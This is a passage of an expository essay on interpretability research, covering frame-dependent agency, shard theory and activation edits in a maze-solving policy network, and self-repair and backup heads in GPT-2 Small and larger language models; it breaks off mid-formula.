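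Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They call a set of these choices a reference frame, which has four parts: a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The principle for goals is necessary because any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. They note that the boundary around a learning system that uses a neural network could enclose every layer or just the last few.

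The choice of variables matters just as much for a head. If the only variables are the head's output and the score of "love", the head appears to be the source of the reduction. Including the earlier layers makes the head seem more like a relay, because it acts when they have already raised that word's score.

Moving the boundary can also change how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for learning systems in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Treated separately, the critic is an agent that tries to make its estimates match the actual reward and the actor is an agent that tries to get a high estimate, but treated as one system they are a single agent that tries to get reward. The procedure also couldn't tell two parts with exactly the same goal from a single part, because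 it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to select frames. They describe their argument as philosophical, not a formal proof. Some answers can be better than others even though they depend on the frame. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who knows the frame can check either figure. The greater danger is that a researcher will try several frames and report the one in which the part looks like an agent. Stating the frame before the test prevents this, and repeating the test with a different boundary shows how much the result depends on the choice.

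*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internals. One difficulty is telling similar goals apart, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in less than a certain time. The paper also discusses Xu and Rivera's attempt to detect goal-directedness with classifiers trained on activations from networks that had learned with sparse or dense loss functions. Even if such a classifier reliably distinguishes the two kinds of training, that doesn't show that sparse training makes a network goal-directed. These are good reasons to distrust a general goal-directedness score, but they matter less when comparing two stated descriptions of one part, because the comparison only has to establish which description predicts the part's outputs better.

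### When a goal description earns its place

A goal description of a part must therefore do better than the best mechanical description, and one way to do better is by compression. If a part reached the same result through dozens of rules, each for a different kind of input and with nothing else in common, a sentence about the result could replace the whole list and might correctly predict what the part does with a new kind of input. A goal description of the head in GPT-2 Small would not be much shorter than the mechanical one, because one short rule already covers most of what the head does.

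A goal description also gains support if it correctly predicts the result of a new intervention. The researcher should pick a case where the two descriptions disagree and write down both predictions beforehand. For example, one could stop the head from attending to the earlier "love" while letting it attend to other words. If the head has the goal of preventing repetition and another way to achieve it, the score of "love" should still fall. According to the mechanical description, the head lowers the scores of the words it attends to, so it should no longer lower the score of "love". If the head still lowered that score, the goal description would have predicted a result that the mechanical one did not.

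If the two descriptions predict the existing data equally well, the goal description can stay as shorthand. It should not count as a finding, because it also implies that the part would look for other means to the goal or respond to changed consequences, and those data are not evidence that it would do either. Followers of Dennett's later view might answer that a goal that predicts as well as a mechanism is just as real. But they would also expect the goal description to keep predicting well under new conditions, so they have the same reason to run the experiment.

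Some goal descriptions hold up only because no result could contradict them. If a researcher says that an attention head wants to prevent repetition, finds a repeated word that it leaves alone, and concludes that the head "did not mind" that repetition, the description only restates what the head did. A mechanical rule has the same problem if the researcher adds an exception after each failure. A fair comparison tests both descriptions on data that was not used to write them.

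For the head in GPT-2 Small, copy suppression leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. A goal description could still help explain some of this remainder. For instance, if the head's purpose is to curb overconfidence, some of the unexplained effect should be strongest where the model's predictions are overconfident, including predictions of words that have not appeared earlier in the text.

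## Telling a part that drives from a part that informs

A goal description can predict behaviour well even if it is applied to the wrong part. Moving the pin on a taxi driver's map changes where the taxi goes, but it does not change the driver's goal of earning a fare. Similarly, when researchers change a component and the network behaves differently, the component may only supply information that other parts use. The best-documented case is the maze-solving network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023), a study that grew out of shard theory.

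### What shard theory claims

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". A shard is a learned influence of this kind. A friendship shard, for example, might affect what a person does when a friend is nearby but not while she fills in a tax form. *Shard Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to artificial networks and adds that reinforcement makes successful shards more likely to become active again.

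Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first reported the maze experiments in a forum post with the same title as the paper. A comment on the post lists the theory's predictions about the inside of a trained agent. The agent should have several goals, each active in different situations. The situations in which it was rewarded should indicate which goal will be active in a new situation. Each goal should consist of smaller circuits that a researcher can change separately. The rival view is that the agent has one fixed objective, which it applies everywhere.

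The definition is very broad. The attention head in GPT-2 Small would count as a shard, since it affects the next word mainly in certain contexts. So would a part that only registers where something is, if this affects the decision. Finding a shard in this sense therefore does not show that any part of the network drives it towards anything.

### The maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Goal misgeneralization is when a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It receives a picture of a maze and assigns a probability to each of a mouse's five possible actions, which are moving in one of four directions or staying still. It learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 10 whenever the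 mouse reached a piece of cheese.

During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. In the tests it could be anywhere. The mouse, which starts at the bottom left, went to the cheese in some test mazes, carried on towards the top right in others, and did neither in a few.

A mouse that simply went to the corner would often have missed the cheese even in training, so it is probably inaccurate to say that the network learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained other networks with the cheese in regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares, and going to the corner would always have earned the reward only in the smallest region.

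Mini and colleagues tried to predict which way the mouse would go. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. In many mazes, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner are the same up to some point, which they call the decision square, and then separate. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes, discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese in the training region, and were left with 5,239. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese:

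log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + b₃·x₃.

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance between the two. All three coefficients were negative, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of new cases. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the three distances removes a little over a third of the errors.

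### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at the channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose positive values moved with it. They used channel 55 for most of their demonstrations.

To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour through the cheese's location, the researchers used activation patching, replacing the channels' values with values saved from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if its walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect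 behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

A second measure gave a less clear result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, then repeated the test with randomly chosen channels.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
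| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference only in the first row, as it should. But 0.88% should be close to zero if the channels carry only the cheese's location, and it is higher than both figures for the random channels. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than they expected. They suspect that they picked channels with large effects of every kind, and they note that an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has to choose.

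They then edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of taking the right step at the i-th square of the direct path and t is the number of steps. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

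P is a typical probability for one step, not the chance of arriving. On a ten-step path, a P of 0.695 gives the mouse about a 2.6% chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move, and a P of 0.647 gives it about a 1.3% chance. Still, the edits made the direct path more probable, even for squares far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other circuits that respond to cheese, which the researchers had not found.

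To guard against hindsight, the team members separately wrote down what they expected throughout the project, as Turner (TurnTrout on the forum) explains in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He admits, though, that he was too excited to record a prediction before he first moved the positive values in channel 55.

### Where the cheese is, or a desire for it

The forum post presents channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected in a comment on Turner and colleagues that the channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The channel changes when the cheese moves, as such a belief should, whereas the agent's desire for cheese, if it has one, should stay the same.

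The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole computation that draws the mouse to a target, which is the cheese if there is any. Changing where the network represents the cheese as being then counts as changing part of the motivation. The reply's second point was that any motivation must consist of operations that are not themselves motivations, so someone looking closely at one piece can always say that it only represents where the cheese is. This is homuncular decomposition again. The general point is correct, and the reader accepted it.

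But the reply doesn't answer the objection. Even if a drive has parts that are not drives, one can still ask which part does which job. A thermostat's sensor and dial are both simple mechanisms that affect when the heating comes on, but only the dial sets the temperature that the thermostat maintains. If "motivation" covers the whole path from the picture to the move, the word no longer distinguishes the part that sets the aim from the part that supplies information. The reader also gave a practical reason for keeping the distinction. Someone who controls a system by giving it false beliefs can't rely on the result once the system makes complicated plans, because the same false belief may lead to many different actions. Changing the part that sets the aim, if there is one, would be more dependable. The defender of the post agreed that editing beliefs would not scale.

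A better argument for the motivational reading is that different cheese-tracking channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze. On this view, each channel feeds its own cheese-seeking computation. That would fit shard theory well, but it places the drive downstream of the channel. The same evidence also fits a network that stores one fact in several places and uses each copy for a different purpose.

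### What the interventions can and cannot separate

Moving the positive value in channel 55 can't decide between the two readings, since both predict that the mouse will go to the new place. Another of the team's interventions is more useful. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse at the start, and took the difference in activations at the middle layer. Adding a multiple of this "cheese vector" at every later step gives

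new activations = old activations + α · (activations with cheese − activations without cheese).

With α = −1, the probability of moving towards the cheese fell substantially across 100 mazes. With α = +1, it did not change.

| Intervention | If the vector says where the cheese is | If the vector sets how strongly cheese attracts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract it | Same behaviour as with the cheese hidden | Less cheese-seeking | Often the same as hiding the cheese |
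| Add it with the cheese in view | Little or no change | More cheese-seeking | No change |
| Subtract it in a maze with the cheese somewhere else | No effect | Less cheese-seeking | Works only if the cheese is within about two squares of its old position |

The last two rows suggest that the vector informs the network about the cheese rather than driving the mouse towards it. If the vector controlled how strongly cheese attracts the mouse, it should work wherever the cheese is, and increasing it should change behaviour in mazes where the mouse had passed the cheese by. Mini and colleagues similarly think that subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place. But in a few mazes they found that subtracting the vector led to different behaviour from hiding the cheese, so this account is incomplete.

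The results for channel 55 also suggest that the channels supply a location and later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. When the saved channel values came from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse tended to continue towards the top right.

The team also made a vector for the top-right corner. They took the activations for a maze in which the mouse could get further up at the top right, and subtracted those for the ordinary maze. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and the researchers suggest that it raises the corner's priority. But subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The two mazes also differ in which squares the mouse can reach, so the vector may just carry the information that a path exists.

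A cleaner experiment would need a network with more than one use for the cheese's location. Researchers could train one on mazes with green borders, where the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and mazes with red borders, where it loses reward for touching the cheese and has to find an exit. They would then look for a channel that tracks the cheese in both kinds of maze and give it a false location. If the channel informs, the mouse should approach the false location in green mazes and avoid it in red ones. If the channel drives the mouse towards a place, the mouse should approach the false location in both. If a channel tracked the cheese only in green mazes, even though the cheese was just as visible in red ones, that would be some evidence of a drive. The existing network can't show this difference because it was trained only to reach the cheese, never to avoid it.

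A partial test would not require new training. Networks trained this way usually have a second output that estimates future reward. If channel 55 informs the rest of the network, giving it a false cheese location close to the mouse should raise that estimate as well as change the next move. If only the move changed, the channel would look more like something that pushes the mouse in one direction.

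Another comment on Turner and colleagues proposed a test by layer. Subtracting the cheese from the picture would just hide it, and subtracting it in later layers should do the same as long as they are still decoding the picture. Planning would begin at the layer where the subtraction stops working. This idea is sensible but difficult to carry out. A vector computed with the mouse at the start may fail in a late layer only because the mouse has since moved. If the researchers recompute the vector for every position, subtracting it restores exactly the activations without cheese, so the subtraction works in every layer.

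### Several goals or one

Even if channel 55 only supplies information, the network as a whole could still have several competing drives. Mini and colleagues infer from their regression that the network pursues different goals in different mazes, but this does not follow from the regression's accuracy alone. A commuter whose single goal is to get home quickly may take the bus on some days and the train on others, and a few facts about the timetable would predict which.

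Their stronger argument concerns straight-line distance. Suppose the network had one simple utility function that gave the cheese a value C and the corner a value K, and discounted both by a factor γ (less than 1) for each step needed to reach them. With m steps to the cheese and n to the corner, the mouse should choose the cheese when C·γᵐ > K·γⁿ, which is the same as

m − n < log(C/K) / log(1/γ).

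This condition depends only on the number of steps, so the utility function is wrong if cheese that looks close attracts the mouse more than cheese that looks distant when both are the same number of steps away. The researchers think a coalition of heuristics, each with influence that varies by situation, describes the behaviour more naturally.

The evidence that straight-line distance has such an effect is thin. The straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the regression's accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, and including it did not help in some regressions on a second batch of mazes. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three of them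 and had the opposite sign in a fourth, while the other two coefficients were negative in every network. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps has an effect and more cautious about the straight-line distance.

The evidence is stronger for the distance from the cheese to the corner. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another. The simple utility function above can't explain this, but a slightly more complicated one might. The researchers suggest one in which the mouse gains utility on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed amount for the cheese, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. They doubt it would predict the details but say it deserves a fair test.

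A real effect of straight-line distance could also come from how information flows through the network, without any coalition of drives. Convolutional layers pass signals only between neighbouring positions, so by the middle of this network a piece of cheese has affected only the activations around it. The network may respond more to nearby cheese because more of its signal has reached the positions around the mouse.

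### Would a better-trained mouse just seek cheese?

One reader of the team's statistics argued that the mixture of influences came from the training, and predicted that a network trained with cheese at 25 squares scattered over the maze would almost always find it. The reader also thought that a different algorithm, such as DreamerV3, would do better even with the original training. DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings and trains its policy on that model. The reader would bet at even odds that an agent trained this way would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%.

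Turner answered that the network was not weak. Langosco and colleagues had trained it until it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had done so too. He said he would be somewhat surprised by a figure above 90% for DreamerV3 and very surprised by one above 99%. He agreed that scattering the cheese might produce something closer to a general tendency to seek it. Langosco and colleagues had found that networks trained with larger cheese regions were more likely to learn the intended goal, though Turner noted that even the network trained on the 15 × 15 region sometimes went to the corner.

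The reply does not affect the findings about this network, but it limits what they show about others. Langosco and colleagues wanted a network whose training left the goal ambiguous, so it is not surprising that its behaviour depends on two things that went together in training. Even if a mouse always found the cheese, it might have a single goal, or several influences that all pointed to the cheese in the mazes tested. Researchers would again have to look inside the network to find out which.

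### Later work on the maze

Researchers have done some replication, mostly on closely related networks. Turner reported that the cheese vector had similar effects in networks trained with other cheese regions, and that new networks of the same design, trained by Mini, behaved in much the same way. The main findings are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the original network. Many of its channels can be read as "go up", "go right" and so on. When the cheese is in the 5 × 5 training region, following them leads to the cheese. When it is elsewhere, they often indicate the path to the top-right corner. The network adds up the channels' contributions to each direction, and the mouse goes to the cheese if that path has a higher total than the path to the corner.

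This fits shard theory less well than it seems to, although a commenter on *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* saw the resemblance and its author agreed that the fit was good. Most neural networks produce an output by adding up contributions, so the addition is not evidence for shards. These components are closer to drives than channel 55 is, because they favour a particular move. But they sometimes push towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, so none of them can be the cheese shard or the corner shard.

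Further experiments on the same network used mazes without walls. Simple classifiers could detect cheese from the activations in most layers, but the cheese clearly changed the mouse's moves only when it was close. Information can therefore be present in most of a network's layers and still have little effect on what the network does. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse headed clearly for the top right only near the edges, and in the middle it had no consistent direction. Someone who described the mouse as wanting to reach the corner would have expected it to head the same way everywhere.

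In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined another result from Langosco and colleagues, in which agents that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line seemed to prefer an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on over 10 million runs. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the line through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The apparent preference therefore came from how the agents recognised their target.

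## Judging apparent purpose in self-repair

Self-repair is the partial recovery of an output after researchers remove part of a network. It looks like the persistence that some philosophers took as a sign of having goals. Whether the remaining parts "step in" or "take over", as it is natural to say, depends on what the later parts respond to. Researchers first noticed the effect in a small circuit in GPT-2 Small, and they now understand that circuit well enough to give a fairly detailed answer.

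### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification. One can solve it by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one left. They scored GPT-2 Small by the logit margin, the right name's logit minus the other name's. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

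Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output along a chosen path with what it would have been if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and measured how far the margin fell. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads, which do roughly the following in the example.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the word has occurred before. Some other heads produce the same signal by a longer route.
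2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect this signal and change what later heads look for, so that those heads attend less to both occurrences of "John".
3. Also at the final "to", name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the score of whatever name they attend to.

The three name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9. Two negative name-movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head from earlier sections. In this sentence it lowers the right answer's score, whereas after "All's fair in love and" it helps the right word, "war". The head follows the same rule in both cases, and the rule helps only when the repeated word is wrong.

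The eight backup name-movers are the parts of the circuit that look most purposeful. According to Wang and colleagues, they do not normally copy the name to the output, but start doing so when somebody removes the regular name-movers.

### What changes when the name-movers are gone

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal on sentences of a single form, for which the margin starts at 2.57. Setting the outputs of the three name-movers to zero lowered the margin by only 0.28. Removing the name-movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

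This pattern shows redundancy, which does not require a purpose. If either of two brackets can hold up a shelf, removing one makes little difference, but removing both brings the shelf down. The heads differ from brackets in that they clearly change when others are removed, while a remaining bracket only carries more weight. The table's columns do not add up to the full margin because they list only the heads' direct contributions, and other layers supply the rest.

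| Heads | Intact model | Without the name-movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups already contributed 0.57 before the recovery, and they account for only about half of it. Gong and colleagues attribute the recovery to the backups when they introduce the example, but in their measurements the other heads gain just as much, because they switch from lowering the margin to raising it.

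Copy suppression explains much of that other half. Removing the name-movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 has less to suppress and subtracts less. It would also subtract less in any sentence where earlier layers did not favour a repeated word, so it doesn't need a mechanism for detecting that a part is missing.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the recovery comes about in this way. For each later head c, they compared its contribution to the margin before the removal (x_c) with its contribution afterwards (y_c). The head's share of the self-repair is

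(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ),

where the sum covers all the heads after the name-movers. The two negative heads together had a share of 39%. McDougall and colleagues also found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism, so copy suppression cannot be the whole explanation. The backups are a harder case for anyone who doubts that self-repair has a purpose, because they give more help after the damage instead of merely doing less harm.

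### The Hydra effect and other kinds of repair

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off, and wrote of "actively self-repairing computations". They admit that the myth does not fit very well, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the network still performs worse on average.

In "The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023), researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model short factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed much more to the model's preferred answer after the replacement, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of that answer, lowered it less.

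Dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training, could teach a network to compensate for missing parts. Google DeepMind trained this model without any form of dropout, so the compensation must have another origin.

Erasure by late layers can create the appearance of repair without any change in what those layers do. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that an early layer adds u to the logit of the right answer and a late layer always subtracts a fixed share k of whatever the early layer added. The result is

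u − k·u = (1 − k)·u.

With u = 10 and k = 0.7, the two layers together add 3. Removing the early layer therefore lowers the total by 3 points instead of 10, and an observer would report that the network had made up for 70% of the loss, about the proportion McGrath and colleagues found for middle layers. But the late layer multiplied its input by −0.7 both before and after the removal. Their model is more complicated, because a later attention layer also increased its contribution.

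Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of a narrow task. They defined the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several models, removing any one of many later-layer heads led to some self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly across tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

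Some of this repair comes from the rescaling step before the final matrix, which researchers often ignore. The model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and the division magnifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

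In an invented case, the original logit is 12, the head supplied 0.5 of it and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. Rescaling has restored nearly half of the lost 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found self-repair after removing a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a model whose design leaves nothing after that head except the division.

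Small groups of MLP neurons also contribute to the repair. These neurons normally erase some of what earlier parts have written, and they erase less when the earlier part is missing. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has one clear mechanism. More speculatively, they discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer improves a running guess at the next token. If this is correct, self-repair is a side effect, because later layers would correct a guess made worse by removing a component just as they correct any other poor guess. Self-repair would also be a little closer to purposeful than if erasure explained it, since the layers would be responding to the error itself. The evidence for the hypothesis is still preliminary.

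### Backups for particular heads

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues compare two effects of removing the same head. For a head u and a set S of primary heads, such as the three name-movers, the score is

score(u) = size of u's effect when S is already gone − size of u's effect in the intact model.

The size of an effect is how far it shifts the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. The score is high for a head that becomes important only after the removal, and low for a head that is always important, because its importance cancels out.

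This method, conditional co-ablation, ranked the eight known backups highly among the 141 candidate heads. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model gave only 0.603. However, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads ranked by conditional co-ablation.

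This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list, of five weak name-copying heads, using only measurements of the intact model. Three of these were known backups, and conditional co-ablation found the five with an AUC of 0.983.

The change in the backups contributes to the recovery. After removing the name-movers, the researchers held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

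The backups are also specific to the name-movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that were most like the name-movers in depth and in how much removing them reduced the margin and shifted the model's predictions. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the known backups did not stand out.

The backups' specificity fits poorly with the idea that they aim at the right answer, though it may seem like evidence of purpose because an understudy also learns one particular role. A part with that aim should help whenever support for the right name falls, whatever the cause. A head that simply takes its input from the name-movers would respond to the loss of those heads but not to equal damage elsewhere. The evidence is not decisive, because the AUC only measures how heads rank against one another, and because the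 matched sets did little damage, which left little to repair.

The results beyond this circuit are weaker. The score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on other groups of heads and other forms of prompt, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. When the researchers applied the method to heads that continue repeated sequences in eight other models, the heads it selected did better than random ones in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

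### Compensation as a fixed gain

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is present before anybody removes anything. Removal compares only two conditions, with the signal and without it, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. To tell them apart, they varied the strength of the signal.

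They gave four language models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Suppose that such a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

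a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ.

A dose (λ) of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between its values for true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, though the researcher usually does not know which. Replacing the activation with a value v is a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then m = 4 and Δ = −4, so setting it to zero is a dose of −2. A researcher who did this to delete the signal would instead push it well beyond its opposite, and any compensation would look larger than it should.

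At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later part contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the part's activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. A positive contribution helps the right verdict and a negative one hinders it. The contributions roughly followed

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the upstream neuron carries no signal, and γ is a fixed gain. A part with a negative gain is called a counterweight because its contribution falls as the signal gets stronger, and one with a positive gain is called a relay because it passes the signal on. Of the 81 parts that the upstream neurons could affect, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

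#### An apparent rescue

A fixed gain can look like purposeful repair. Suppose a made-up counterweight contributes E = 0.5 − 1.5λ to the right answer, where λ scales the signal. In the intact network (λ = 1) it contributes −1.0, so it hinders the right answer. It contributes +0.5 when the signal is removed (λ = 0) and +2.0 when the signal is inverted (λ = −1). The part does the same multiplication and addition in all three cases, and nothing in the formula detects a failure. Yet someone who saw only these numbers might say that the part noticed a failure, switched to helping, and tried harder as the failure got worse.

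The next table compares it with an imaginary switch that contributes −1.0 until the signal drops below a quarter of its normal strength, and +0.5 from then on.

| Dose λ | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | +2.0 | +0.5 |

An experimenter who only removed the signal would see identical results for both parts. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to halve or invert the signal.

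The actual counterweights often changed less than this one. By Ahmad and colleagues' fitted values, averaged over true and false statements, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed about −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 with the signal removed and +0.51 with it inverted. Removing the signal therefore only made this neuron hinder the right verdict less, and it helped only when the signal was inverted. Their example from Qwen2.5-7B still hindered the right verdict when the signal was fully inverted.

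#### How well the law holds

There is good evidence that the gain is a standing property of the network. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the range of the part's contribution. The gain's size also depended on the weights alone. Parts whose input weights lined up better with the upstream neuron's output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The same alignment predicts the part's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the correlation is not specific to the gain.

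The figure of 68 out of 81 counts every part whose gain was reliably different from zero, whether or not its response was a straight line. A slightly curved line predicted the half doses considerably better than a straight one, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The published values are also averages over hundreds of pairs of statements, so they could look smooth even if a part switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

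The researchers tested one task, at a single word of the answer, and chose the parts because their output weights favoured or disfavoured words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". This is a narrow basis for their claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of up to 30%, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so both figures could be right for the cases they describe.

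Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, which they had not selected. They moved the signal in heads 9.6 and 9.9 towards its value in a sentence with the two names swapped. This time, their test for whether a head followed the law also limited how curved its response could be. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers passed, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a gain of −0.89, about seven times as strong as the next strongest.

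Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded, and the third, 11.10, had a curved response. Head 11.10 receives much of the signal through 10.7, so the researchers included 10.7 in the intervention instead of letting it vary freely. The response of 11.10 then became almost straight. A complicated reaction to damage can thus come from a sequence of simple ones.

### Whether both accounts can be right

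Gong and colleagues write that removing the name-movers wakes up dormant heads, while Ahmad and colleagues deny that removal recruits anything. The two accounts are nevertheless compatible on most points. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in an intact model can fail to reveal a perfectly dormant backup. Their proof uses an example in which the signal for the right answer is

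q + (1 − q)·b,

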